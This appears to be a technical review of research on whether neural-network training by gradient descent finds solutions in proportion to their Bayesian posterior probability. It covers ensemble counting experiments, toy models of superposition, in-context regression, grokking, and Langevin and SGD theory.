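With large datasets, the mismatch could be enormous. The paraphrase dataset that Juneja and colleagues used contains 400,000 question pairs. If one cluster's average training loss were lower by just 0.001, fit alone would favor it in the posterior by a factor of $e^{400}$. A learning coefficient lower by about 31 in the other cluster would cancel this. Training regularly reaches both clusters, but either could hold practically all the posterior probability, depending on the differences in training loss and learning coefficient, which nobody has measured for these clusters.

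The dispute has had little effect on practice, because plain ensembles predict well. McAfee and Barnes report that even ensemble methods with proofs of convergence to the posterior have not beaten plain ensembles. But good predictions are not evidence that an ensemble approximates the posterior well. In the HMC experiments, the ensemble was more accurate on corrupted images than the posterior average it was supposed to approximate. People can therefore use an ensemble to improve forecasts without settling the dispute, but they cannot find the probability of the coin rule, given the data and the prior, simply by counting the members that follow it.

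### Solutions that training never reaches

Retraining samples from a different distribution than the Bayesian posterior. Fehlauer and colleagues define it as the distribution over weights that a network's architecture and training procedure produce when only the seed changes. With enough runs, we can estimate how often each solution appears. A solution that appears in 10% of runs has a 35% chance of being absent from an ensemble of ten. If a solution never appears in 100 runs, its frequency is probably below 3%.

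Sometimes only a few training runs find a solution that generalizes. McCoy and colleagues report that Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 small recurrent networks on a task that requires combining simple operations in new ways. Most failed on new combinations, but a few succeeded. An ordinary ensemble of five or ten networks would probably have included none of the successful ones.

These frequencies also depend on batch size and learning rate, which don't affect the posterior for a given dataset and prior. Hepburn and colleagues trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on different halves of a dataset. With small batches and a high learning rate, the two networks ended in different basins. With larger batches or a lower learning rate, they could end in the same one.

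A basin can also contain networks with a lower loss outside the training data than the ones training finds there. Juneja and colleagues moved along the line between two models in the same basin, both of which relied on word overlap. The loss on HANS pairs fell well below its value at either end, although accuracy did not always improve.

If no run reaches a solution, its posterior probability could be tiny, or it could be large even though gradient descent rarely reaches the solution. None of McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs produced a model that reliably handled the sentence about the senators and managers, and more runs of the same kind could not show which explanation is right.

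## Counting experiments: how often gradient descent finds each function

We can check whether the posterior predicts where training ends by comparing the share of training runs that reach a solution with that solution's posterior probability. Retraining many times gives the share of runs. The posterior probability is usually too hard to compute, but several teams have estimated it for small classification tasks, and in some of these it closely matches the share of runs.

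### The first comparison

The idea grew out of the finding that random weights mostly produce simple functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with a bound from algorithmic information theory, which studies how far data can be compressed:

$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

Here $P(f)$ is the prior probability of a function, $\tilde K(f)$ estimates the length of its shortest description, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. If $a=1$, each extra bit of estimated description length halves the upper bound on $P(f)$. The bound alone doesn't imply that simple functions are common, since a uniform distribution over functions also satisfies it. The team had to measure the bias toward simple functions by sampling random networks.

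That bias helps explain trained networks only if training preserves it. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested whether it does on their network with seven on/off inputs. They trained on 118 of the 128 possible input combinations, which left 1,024 ways to answer the other ten. Plain SGD often failed to fit the training set, so they used the common variant Adam and a version of SGD that returns more often to examples the network gets wrong. Training produced each function about as often as expected from its estimated posterior probability, with some scatter.

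The match became much worse, however, when the team reduced the standard deviation of the prior weights from 10 to 1. In separate experiments on images, the variance of the trained weights was about ten times smaller than that of the priors. The team took this as a possible sign that SGD favors better solutions than random sampling does.

### A million runs on handwritten digits

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, extended the comparison to larger networks and real data. In their main experiment, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. The team trained the network a million times, each time starting from new random weights and stopping after the first pass through the data that left no training errors. After each run, they recorded the network's answers on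 the same 100 test images.

They define a function as such a list of 100 answers. Two networks count as the same function if their lists are identical, even if the networks classify other images differently. There are $2^{100}$ possible lists, or about $10^{30}$.

In the simplest version of their calculation, the likelihood is 1 for a function that labels every training image correctly and 0 for any other. By the equal-fit rule, the posterior odds between any two functions that fit are the same as their prior odds.

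Drawing random weights until a network fit 10,000 images would take far too long, so the team used the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network with random weights, whose covariance function depends on the architecture. If the labels are 1 and −1 and the loss is squared error, conditioning on the training data gives an exact normal distribution for the outputs on the 100 test images. The team drew a million samples from this distribution, assigned positive outputs to one class and the rest to the other, and counted how often each list of 100 labels appeared.

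Training and posterior sampling both found 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each total, and for the most common functions the two frequencies typically agreed to within a factor of ten. An average function has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so both methods concentrated on the same tiny fraction of the possible functions. The average error was also similar, at 1.88% for trained networks and 1.61% for posterior samples.

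The team found strong correlations for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and somewhat weaker correlations for a recurrent network that classified film reviews and a fully connected network on measurements of the ionosphere. Some of these experiments used the more common cross-entropy loss, which required a further approximation to the posterior and may have weakened the correlations.

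A factor of ten matters much more when only two rules are in contention than when probabilities range over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Suppose the posterior assigns 60% probability to the coin rule and 40% to the rightward rule. If the odds in training differ from the posterior odds by up to a factor of ten in either direction, between 13% and 94% of runs could follow the coin rule.

The digit task also involved little competition between rules. Mingard and colleagues found that some test images were much harder than others, and that mistakes on different images were nearly independent, so the probability of a whole list of answers was roughly the product of the probabilities of each answer. If networks misread one image 30% of the time, another 20% and a third 10%, and never misread the rest, the fully correct list has a probability of $0.7\times0.8\times0.9\approx0.50$. Training and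 the posterior can match on such a task by having similar error rates on each image. Switching between two rules such as the coin rule and the rightward rule would instead change many answers together.

### What the optimizer changes

Unlike the posterior, the training frequencies depended on batch size. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, Mingard and colleagues measured an average error of 1.13% for batches of 32 images, 2.20% for 128 and 2.67% for 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for batches of 512 lowered the error to 2.14% and made the frequencies of the common functions very similar to those for batches of 128. With squared error loss, larger batches gave better results.

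The frequencies also depended on the optimizer. Adam and Adagrad produced similar frequencies, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably. Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects. In their view, the posterior explains why networks generalize at all, and optimizer settings explain smaller differences in performance.

The match between gradient descent and posterior sampling nearly disappeared when 20% of the training images had random labels. Functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3% of the posterior samples but only 24.3% of the training runs, so about three quarters of the runs ended in functions that posterior sampling never produced. Average error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the posterior samples.

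Mingard and colleagues explain both results by comparing a function's volume in weight space with the set of starting points from which training reaches it. If one function's volume is larger by many orders of magnitude, training will probably reach that function more often, despite the other influences on training. Random labels make the volumes closer in size, so those other influences matter more. By the same reasoning, when the posterior splits 60/40 between two rules, it should be a poor guide to how often training finds each one.

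*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that gradient descent with the right kind of added noise eventually samples the posterior, which is a theoretical reason to expect some resemblance between the two. But these runs stopped as soon as they fitted the data, so they may have been far too short for that result to apply.

### Changing the prior on purpose

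A correlation between posterior and training frequencies doesn't establish that the prior causes the training results. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) therefore changed the prior and examined the effect on training. They returned to functions with seven on/off inputs, but used a ten-layer network with tanh units. Raising the standard deviation of its random weights from 1 to 8 makes complex functions much more common in the prior.

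They trained both versions on 64 randomly chosen inputs and tested them on the other 64. The version with the weaker preference for simplicity made many more mistakes on simple target functions, and both did badly on very complex ones.

The team also predicted how complex the learned functions would be. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of all inputs fits $m$ random training examples with probability about $(1-\epsilon)^m$. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 5% of inputs fits all of them about 4% of the time. Multiplying this probability by the prior probability of each level of complexity reproduced the main trends in 1,000 training runs, for both versions of the network and for several targets and training set sizes.

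This is better evidence for the prior's influence than a correlation alone. But the same random distribution served as the prior and supplied the starting weights for training, so the experiment changed both at once, and part of the effect could come from the starting weights.

### Random networks that fit the data

Peleg and Hein (2024) object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the Gaussian process requires infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. Networks in that limit also learn no new internal features, unlike practical ones. The digit experiment trained finite networks, and their results still matched the infinite-width posterior. However, it didn't sample the finite network's posterior, which could differ from both the infinite-width posterior and the training results.

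Peleg and Hein avoided the approximation with a method called Guess and Check. It draws random weights and keeps only the networks that label every training example correctly, which gives exact posterior samples under the all-or-nothing likelihood. It works only for very small training sets, because random guesses match even 16 binary labels only once in 65,536 tries on average.

With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, randomly drawn networks averaged about 83% accuracy on test images, while SGD reached 96.3%. If SGD found each function as often as the posterior implies, these averages would be equal. When SGD started from random networks that already fitted all 16 images, further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. Widening the networks improved SGD's results but hardly affected those of random sampling. Deepening them made random sampling's results worse, while SGD's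 either got worse or stayed about the same.

An earlier study by Chiang and colleagues found similar accuracy for SGD and random sampling. Peleg and Hein reproduced this result (83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for random sampling) by drawing the starting weights from the same wide range. Such weights produce large outputs, so once a network fits the data, its loss is already tiny and SGD almost stops moving. With standard starting weights, SGD continued to networks that separated the two classes by a wider margin.

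Random sampling has done better in experiments with larger training sets. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, found that typical low-loss networks did at least as well as networks trained by SGD on four tasks, though the advantage shrank in wider networks. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflicting results.

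They studied networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1, using the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics. It takes a random walk through weight space and increasingly penalizes combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. Once it visits all combinations about equally, the size of each penalty shows how many weight settings produce that combination. The table gives the test accuracy of their basic network on MNIST, now with all ten digits as classes. "Random fit" is the most common test accuracy among networks that label every training image correctly.

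| Training images | Random fit | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

SGD's advantage over random fitting fell from 27.4 points to 6.7. Pakman and colleagues tested three networks on two datasets with both training methods, and in all twelve comparisons the gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30, though in four it grew between 300 and 600. The ratio of error rates can grow even as the accuracy gap shrinks. In the table, the random networks make 1.7 times as many mistakes as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600.

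More data may not close the gap for every architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network. It proves that when the network is wide enough compared with its depth, most weight settings that fit the data generalize poorly, but gradient descent finds ones that generalize well.

### Functions that match only on familiar images

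All these experiments compare networks on inputs of the same kind as the training data. The probability of a list of test answers is the sum of the probabilities of all the solutions that give those answers, so a list can have the same probability under gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior even when the individual solutions have different probabilities.

Suppose a list of test answers has 10% of the posterior probability and also turns up in 10% of training runs. Among networks that give these answers, the posterior could assign 60% to the coin rule and the rest to the rightward rule, while training produces the coin rule only 10% of the time. The count would still show perfect agreement. The 100 BERT models scored nearly the same on ordinary sentence pairs and very differently on HANS, which shows that differences this large can go undetected on familiar test data.

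In the HMC experiments on noisy digits, single posterior samples were much less accurate than networks trained by SGD. The two would be about equally accurate if SGD found each function on those images as often as the posterior implies. The mismatch could come from the prior rather than the optimizer, because the prior allowed larger weights on always-black pixels than SGD's usual starting values do. A fair count would therefore use the same distribution for the prior and the starting weights.

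### A count on shifted inputs

The network with seven on/off inputs would be a good place to close this gap. Instead of training on a random half of the 128 inputs, researchers could train on the 64 in which the first input is on exactly when one, but not both, of the next two is on. "Copy the first input" and "check whether exactly one of the next two is on" would then give the same answer on every training example and opposite answers on the other 64 inputs. Those 64 are the only inputs outside the training data, so a run's answers on them would fully define its function.

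The researchers would train the network from many random starts and record how often it followed each rule, a mixture of the two, or neither. They would then sample the posterior of the same finite network and compare the shares in the two sets. About 1,000 runs would estimate a 60% share to within roughly three percentage points. Repeating the comparison with other pairs of rules, optimizers and batch sizes would show whether any match was a coincidence.

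For images, the researchers would choose a set of familiar test images and a set of shifted images on which the candidate rules disagree. They would compare only networks that give the same answers on the familiar images, which would isolate the differences that earlier counts could not detect. The shifted set would have to be small, because Mingard and colleagues estimate that doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of runs needed, for example from a million to a trillion. Ten shifted images allow only 1,024 lists of answers, few enough to count. With more images, the researchers could group the lists by the rule they follow most closely.

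Counting also misses solutions that training reaches very rarely. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) gives a way to estimate the prior probability of the region around a trained network in which behavior stays nearly the same. Networks deliberately trained to generalize badly had smaller regions than ordinary ones. The paper proposes using a similar method to estimate the probability of starting weights that lead to a given behavior after training. If the regions were defined by behavior on shifted inputs, the two estimates together would allow a comparison even for a rule that appeared in none of a million training runs.

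## Small models in which posterior and training can be compared directly

The counting experiments compared lists of answers on familiar inputs without identifying the solutions behind them. In a few very small models, researchers know the competing solutions. They can calculate or estimate each solution's learning coefficient λ and check whether training moves between solutions in the same order as the posterior does when data accumulate.

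### Six inputs and two hidden numbers

The toy model of superposition is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Elhage and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to study how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. Chen and colleagues used a version with six inputs and two hidden numbers. Each training example has a single nonzero input, chosen at random, with a random size between 0 and 1. The network computes

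$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

where $W$ has two rows and six columns, and $b$ contains six biases. Each column of $W$ is an arrow in the plane that represents one input. The loss is the average squared distance between the input and its reconstruction.

Arrows that point in similar directions interfere with each other, so good solutions spread them out into a regular polygon. The hexagon has an arrow for each of the six inputs, while the pentagon has arrows for only five, and its network always outputs zero for the sixth. Most of the pentagon's loss comes from ignoring this input. The input is active in a sixth of the examples, and its average squared value when active is 1/3, so ignoring it adds 1/18, or about 0.056, to the loss. A variant of the pentagon has a slightly lower loss because it always outputs 1/12 for the sixth input instead of zero.

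| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon with a positive sixth bias | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The hexagon fits better than the pentagon but has a higher λ. By the free energy formula, the posterior should favor the pentagon when there are few examples and the hexagon when there are many.

### The predicted switch

The two free energies are equal when the hexagon's advantage in fit cancels its other costs:

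$$0.02055\,n=1.5\log n+2.75$$

Chen and colleagues estimate the constant term, 2.75, from the prior. A standard normal prior gives the hexagon a lower density because its arrows are longer. The solution is $n=601$. Without the constant it would be about 445, so a term that the theory describes poorly raises the prediction by about a third.

To test the prediction, the team sampled the posterior with a self-tuning version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. For each number of examples, they generated ten datasets, drew 3,000 weight settings per dataset, and sorted the settings by number of corners. The most common shape changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples. With fewer than 400 examples, the samples were too spread out to sort reliably.

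The formula predicted where the switch occurs better than it predicted the odds on either side. With 1,000 examples, it makes the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon, so 3,000 samples should include about two pentagons. In the run that Chen and colleagues display, the pentagons formed a visible cluster. Chance differences between datasets may explain the discrepancy, because the formula uses the expected loss, which can differ from the loss on a particular 1,000 examples.

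The sampler failed at 4,000 examples. Most of the six chains started near the pentagon with a positive bias and rarely left it, and only one reached the hexagon, so the share of hexagons in the sample mostly reflected where the chains had started.

### Gradient descent and the missing hexagon

Chen and colleagues also trained the network by SGD on 1,000 examples. In one set of 30 runs, the network started from a square plus a little random noise. They chose this poor starting point so that the network would pass through several solutions as its loss fell. In a second set of 400 runs, it started from posterior samples for only 100 examples.

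The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly. Each plateau matched a known polygon, and the estimated λ rose as the loss fell. The longest listed sequence goes from one variant of the square to another, then to the pentagon, and finally to the pentagon with a positive bias.

No observed run moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the posterior for 1,000 examples is mostly on the hexagon. The two regions may be far apart, or a high barrier may separate them. The move could also be possible but very unlikely at any one step.

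Training can therefore stay in a solution with little posterior probability for thousands of passes through the data. How often this would happen in ordinary training is less clear, because neither set of runs started from ordinary random weights. Most of the 30 runs that started near a square made no transition. A network with random starting weights might reach the hexagon without first settling into a pentagon.

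### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues hypothesize from these results that whenever training moves a network from one phase to another, the posterior makes the same switch at some number of examples. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, and they call the posterior's switch the antecedent of the one in training.

The hypothesis applies in one direction only. It doesn't require training to make every switch the posterior makes, so the missing move to the hexagon doesn't contradict it. It also doesn't require the two kinds of switch to happen at corresponding times, or a phase's posterior probability to equal the share of training runs that end there.

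The hypothesis does restrict what training can do. A transition in training lowers the loss, and the posterior normally delays a switch to a lower-loss solution only if that solution has a higher λ. A transition that lowered both the loss and λ would therefore count against the hypothesis, unless the constant terms in the free energy favored the first solution strongly enough to delay the switch.

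Chen and colleagues looked for an antecedent to each transition they had observed. They found evidence for most, but the analysis was inconclusive for two transitions between variants of the square. Some of the positive cases are also uncertain. The predicted switch from a square to the pentagon comes at about 380 examples, which is in the range where they distrust their comparison with the samples. They also had no exact values of λ for the squares in this model, and their estimator, at its standard settings, sometimes gave negative values, which are impossible for λ.

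### Two ways to do regression

The polygons differ in how well they fit the training data, and the experiment did not test them on unfamiliar inputs. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studied a problem in which two solutions behave similarly on training tasks but very differently on new ones.

Each training sequence contains 16 pairs $(x,y)$. Every $x$ is a list of eight random numbers, and $y=t^{\top}x$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2=0.125$. The eight weights $t$, called the task, stay the same throughout a sequence. The transformer never receives $t$, so it has to infer the task from the earlier pairs to predict the next $y$. Each sequence's task comes from a fixed pool of $M$ tasks, drawn from a standard normal distribution before training.

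The memorizing predictor considers only tasks in the pool. It averages them, giving more weight to those that better explain the pairs so far:

$$\hat t_{\text{mem}}=\frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} q_m\,t_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} q_m},\qquad q_m=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-t_m^{\top}x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

The ridge predictor ignores the pool and fits a task to the earlier pairs by least squares, with a penalty on large weights. If the rows of $X$ are the earlier inputs and $Y$ contains their outputs, then

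$$\hat t_{\text{ridge}}=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

Both predictors are Bayesian averages over tasks, not over the transformer's weights. The memorizing predictor's prior is uniform over the pool of tasks, and the ridge predictor's prior is the normal distribution that produced the pool.

As a simpler example, let each task be a single slope, and let the pool contain only the slopes 1 and −1. Suppose a new sequence has slope 3 and begins with the pair $(1,3)$. The memorizing predictor estimates a slope of almost exactly 1, because that is the closest slope in the pool, and more pairs won't change this. The ridge predictor estimates $3/1.125\approx2.67$ and approaches 3 as more pairs arrive. If the sequence instead has slope 1 and begins with $(1,1)$, the memorizing predictor estimates almost exactly 1 after that pair, while the ridge predictor estimates 0.89.

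For any finite pool, the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution. The ridge predictor comes close to that loss when the pool is large, and it has the lowest possible loss on new tasks from the normal distribution.

### Training approaches ridge and then leaves it

Carroll and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps at each of many pool sizes and measured its loss on new tasks during training.

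| Tasks in the pool | Loss on new tasks during training | Behavior at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | No approach to ridge | Memorizing |
| 6 and 8 | Partial dip | Memorizing |
| 16 to 128 | Falls toward ridge's loss, then rises | Memorizing |
| 182 and 256 | Falls, then rises partway | In between |
| 362 or more | Falls toward ridge's loss and stays there | Ridge |

They call the temporary approach in the middle rows transient ridge. It lasted longer when the pool of tasks was larger. The loss on new tasks was lowest after about 2,600 steps with 16 tasks and after 14,700 steps with 128. A transformer trained on a pool in this range could handle unfamiliar tasks partway through training but lost much of that ability as training continued.

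The team explains this as a trade-off between loss and λ. With a very small pool, the memorizing solution should have a lower loss and a lower λ than ridge, so there is no reason to expect training to approach ridge. As the pool grows, the memorizing solution must store more tasks, which raises its λ, and its advantage in loss shrinks. Training should then approach ridge first and leave it later.

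Their estimates of λ mostly fit this account. Among transformers that ended up memorizing, λ rose with pool size and passed the estimate for ridge at about the pool size where the detour began. Above 32 tasks, it unexpectedly stopped rising. The team suspects that these transformers only partly implement the memorizing predictor. They could not estimate λ for the memorizing solution at the largest pool sizes, because no run ended in that solution.

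This is better evidence about off-distribution behavior than the counting experiments, because the ranking by loss and λ helps explain a change in how the transformer treats tasks outside its training pool. But the evidence is only qualitative. The team didn't sample the posterior over the transformer's weights, and the main experiment used one random seed, with the same starting weights for every pool. They also estimated λ during training. For some of the pools with a detour, the estimate jumped at about the time the transformer began to move away from ridge, which fits the explanation. For larger ones, the jump was weaker or absent.

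### Transformers that never leave ridge

Because the memorizing predictor always has a slightly lower loss, the posterior should eventually favor it for every finite pool, provided that the network can represent it well enough. But transformers trained on 362 or more tasks continued to predict like ridge regression. This resembles the case where training did not move to the hexagon, except that here nobody has checked whether the posterior had already switched to the other solution.

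Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations but reach no firm conclusion. The network may be too small to memorize that many tasks, and smaller networks did leave ridge only when the pool was slightly smaller. Training may have been too short, but this seems less likely, because the transformer trained on 256 tasks began to turn away from ridge after about 30,000 of the 150,000 steps. The network may also become less able to change. Estimates of λ fell late in training for all pool sizes, and an earlier study of a similar transformer found that many weights collapsed to zero at that stage. Finally, training and the posterior may follow different rules.

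### Explanations without λ

Other researchers explain similar reversals without the learning coefficient. Carroll and colleagues describe two such explanations, both for a classification task in which a network can either use the examples in its context or recall stored labels. Nguyen and Reddy propose that the network learns to use context faster than it learns to recall labels, and that regularization can later weaken its use of context. Chan and colleagues propose that context gives more accurate answers for rare classes until the network has seen enough examples for recall to become more accurate.

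Turnbull and Simon (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*. They studied the same regression problem with kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new input from the training outputs, using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Unlike a transformer, it learns no internal features.

The memorizing predictor can be written as a sum of polynomial terms in the numbers of the sequence. The first-degree term predicts with the average task in the pool. The third-degree terms estimate the current task from products of the earlier inputs and outputs. Ridge regression does roughly the same with a long context, because $X^{\top}X$ is then close to a multiple of the identity matrix. Higher-degree terms depend on finer statistics of the pool and pull the estimate toward the tasks in it.

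Kernel regression needs less data to learn the low-degree terms, so as the data grow it first uses the average task, then approximates ridge, and finally memorizes. Ridge is then a partly learned version of the memorizing predictor, and a model that generalizes to new tasks is underfitting. The approximation to ridge can be rough. With 16 earlier pairs and eight inputs, the third-degree terms recover on average only 64% of a new task.

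The squared error of kernel regression is convex, so it has no separate low-loss regions to rank by λ. The detour through ridge therefore doesn't require two competing phases. It is still compatible with a Bayesian view, because with a suitable noise level, kernel regression predicts the mean of a Gaussian process posterior. A Bayesian learner can move from simple to complex predictions gradually, without switching between phases.

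Turnbull and Simon also tested whether the number of tasks matters in itself. They chose four tasks in three dimensions, with an average of zero and equal spread in every direction. A network with fixed random features began to learn the useful third-degree term after roughly a million samples. Once it had learned that term, it handled new tasks almost perfectly, and it still hadn't memorized the four tasks after a billion samples.

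They then trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks that differed mainly in kurtosis, a statistic that depends on how common extreme values are. The transformer trained on an ordinary random pool began to memorize first. Reducing the excess kurtosis to 30% of its usual value delayed memorization, and the transformer trained on a pool with no excess kurtosis handled new tasks until the end of training.

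The order matches the kernel theory's prediction, and pool size cannot explain it. An explanation based on λ is still possible, because changing the pool also changes the memorizing solution, which changes that solution's λ and advantage in loss. Estimates of λ for these pools would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but does badly on new ones until much later, when it improves abruptly. Power and colleagues described this in 2022 in networks that learn modular addition, where sums wrap around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. If sums wrap around at 53, there are 2,809 possible pairs of inputs, and a typical experiment trains on 40% of them. The test pairs come from the same distribution as the training pairs, so grokking concerns generalization within that distribution.

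Grokking is a useful test because the memorizing and generalizing solutions both have almost no training loss, so the posterior should favor the one with the lower learning coefficient λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* proposes that the generalizing solution has the lower λ. Averaged over 100 seeds, λ estimated from the training data alone rose to a peak and then fell while test accuracy climbed, although training accuracy hardly changed.

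This evidence has two weaknesses. The estimate for the same trained network varied by orders of magnitude with the sampler's settings, so estimates are mainly informative when compared at the same settings. A simpler measure, the average curvature of the loss, also peaked before the network generalized, so the transition alone isn't evidence for λ in particular.

The paper's formulas don't establish the ranking either. For 53 numbers and 1,024 hidden units, they give a λ of at most 27,136 for the memorizing solution and 80,896 for the generalizing one, the opposite of the proposed order. The two values aren't directly comparable because the first assumes the hidden layer is frozen, while the second counts the directions in which both layers can change. The second value would also be lower if the trained network used fewer distinct units, and would fall below 27,136 with 343 or fewer. But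 the estimated λ of the final network grew in proportion to its width, which the paper interprets as a sign that wider networks use their additional units. The claim that λ is lower after grokking therefore rests on the estimated values.

If those estimates are right, λ falls during grokking, whereas it rose during training in the other two experiments. Carroll and colleagues note that their trade-off does not cover a transition that lowers λ, although the smaller terms in the free energy could account for it.

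### Whether free energy predicts the waiting time

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested whether free energy also predicts how long a transition takes. Lakkapragada hypothesized that the number of training steps depends exponentially on the change in free energy, by analogy with Arrhenius's law for the speed of chemical reactions.

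Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. Among those 168, the relationship had the expected direction, but the points lay far from the fitted line. In a second test, with 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, the slope had the opposite sign, but using a different method to detect transitions in the loss curve reversed it again. Lakkapragada calls the second test inconclusive.

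Even the first result is hard to interpret. The analysis left out the 332 networks that had not grokked, which could distort the relationship with waiting time because some of them might have grokked with more training. The analogy with Arrhenius's law is also incomplete, because the law depends on the height of the barrier between two states, while the hypothesis uses the difference between the states. Lakkapragada leaves estimating the barrier to future work.

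### More data and more training steps

To apply the free energy formula to training, researchers replace the number of examples with the number of steps, and no theorem justifies this.

In the polygon and grokking experiments, the training set was fixed, so the posterior did not change during training. A change in the posterior therefore cannot have caused the networks to move between solutions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective* acknowledges this. It uses λ to rank the solutions for a fixed dataset and leaves the timing of the transition to be explained by the optimizer's dynamics.

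The regression experiment is closer to the theory, because each step used 1,024 new sequences and the data grew along with the steps. Even so, a network that has taken one step per batch can be far from the posterior for all the data so far. The transformer with 128 tasks began moving away from ridge after about 15 million sequences. Ignoring the formula's smaller terms, the posterior would switch there only if the gap in λ were about 910,000 times the gap in average negative log-likelihood per sequence. For example, if memorizing lowered the average negative log-likelihood by 0.01, its λ would have to be about 9,100 higher. Carroll and colleagues use the formula only to predict the order of events and don't test it at this level of detail.

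Another difference is that the learning rate affects training but not the posterior for a given set of sequences. In their experiment, it rose steadily over the first 50,000 steps, and every transformer that left ridge began to do so within that period. A slower rise would probably have made them leave later.

There is still some reason to expect the posterior and training to resemble each other, because the posterior concentrates around low points of the loss and gradient descent slows down wherever the loss is nearly flat. Chen and colleagues use this connection to explain why the same polygons appear in both. They add that it doesn't mean the transitions in the posterior must be related to those in training.

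The toy model of superposition is small enough to test the effect of dataset size separately from that of training length. Researchers could train it from ordinary random weights on datasets of 200 to 1,000 examples, with the same number of steps each time, and record what share of runs end in a hexagon. The posterior's share of hexagons rises sharply between 600 and 700 examples. If the share in training rose at the same point, that would be direct evidence that the formula applies to training. If it hardly changed with the number of examples, the similar order of transitions would need another explanation.

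## Theory of noisy training: when it reaches the posterior and when it stays put

Gradient descent with the right kind of random noise eventually samples the posterior, which is the main theoretical reason to expect posterior probabilities to predict the results of training. But SGD's noise is of a different kind, and moving from one solution to another could take far more steps than anyone uses to train a network.

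### Langevin dynamics

Let $L(w)$ be the average training loss plus the prior's contribution, $-\tfrac1n\log p(w)$, so that the posterior is proportional to $\exp(-nL(w))$. Langevin dynamics is gradient descent on $L$ with independent Gaussian noise of equal strength added to every weight at each step:

$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\eta\,\nabla L(w_k)+\sqrt{2\eta\varepsilon}\;\xi_k$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\xi_k$ is a list of standard normal random numbers, and $\varepsilon$ is the temperature, which sets the strength of the noise. If the steps are small, the distribution of the weights eventually settles at

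$$p(w)\propto\exp\!\big(-L(w)/\varepsilon\big)$$

We can check this for a single weight $w$ with loss $L=\tfrac12aw^2$. Each gradient step multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta a$, which reduces its variance $v$ by about $2\eta a v$, and the noise adds $2\eta\varepsilon$ to the variance. These two effects balance when $v=\varepsilon/a$, which is the variance of the bell curve $\exp(-aw^2/2\varepsilon)$.

The long-run distribution is the posterior when $\varepsilon=1/n$, and a tempered posterior with $T=n\varepsilon$ for any other $\varepsilon$. With 10,000 examples, $\varepsilon=0.0001$ gives the posterior and $\varepsilon=0.00001$ gives a cold posterior with $T=0.1$.

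*Lecture notes* (2026), an introduction to the theory of wide networks, points out that the posterior describes an ensemble of trained networks, not any single network. We can collect the ensemble from many separate runs or from widely spaced points in one long run, but only after the distribution has stopped changing.

How long this takes depends on the noise. Suppose the loss has two valleys of equal depth, one twice as wide as the other, and half of all runs start in each. Without noise, every run stays in the valley where it started, so the split remains 50/50. With very weak noise, runs occasionally cross the ridge, and eventually about two thirds of them are in the wide valley. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) describes this as a question of which limit is taken first, since the two orders can give different results. Ordinary gradient descent corresponds to removing the noise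 and then waiting forever, while the posterior at low temperature corresponds to waiting forever and then removing the noise.

### SGD around a single minimum

SGD's randomness comes from the choice of examples in each batch. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out its long-run distribution when the learning rate stays constant. They assume that the gradient noise is Gaussian, that its covariance $C$ is the same everywhere the run goes, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss is a quadratic bowl with curvature matrix $H$. The weights then settle into a Gaussian distribution around the minimum, whose covariance $\Sigma$ satisfies

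$$\Sigma H+H\Sigma=\frac{\eta}{b}\,C$$

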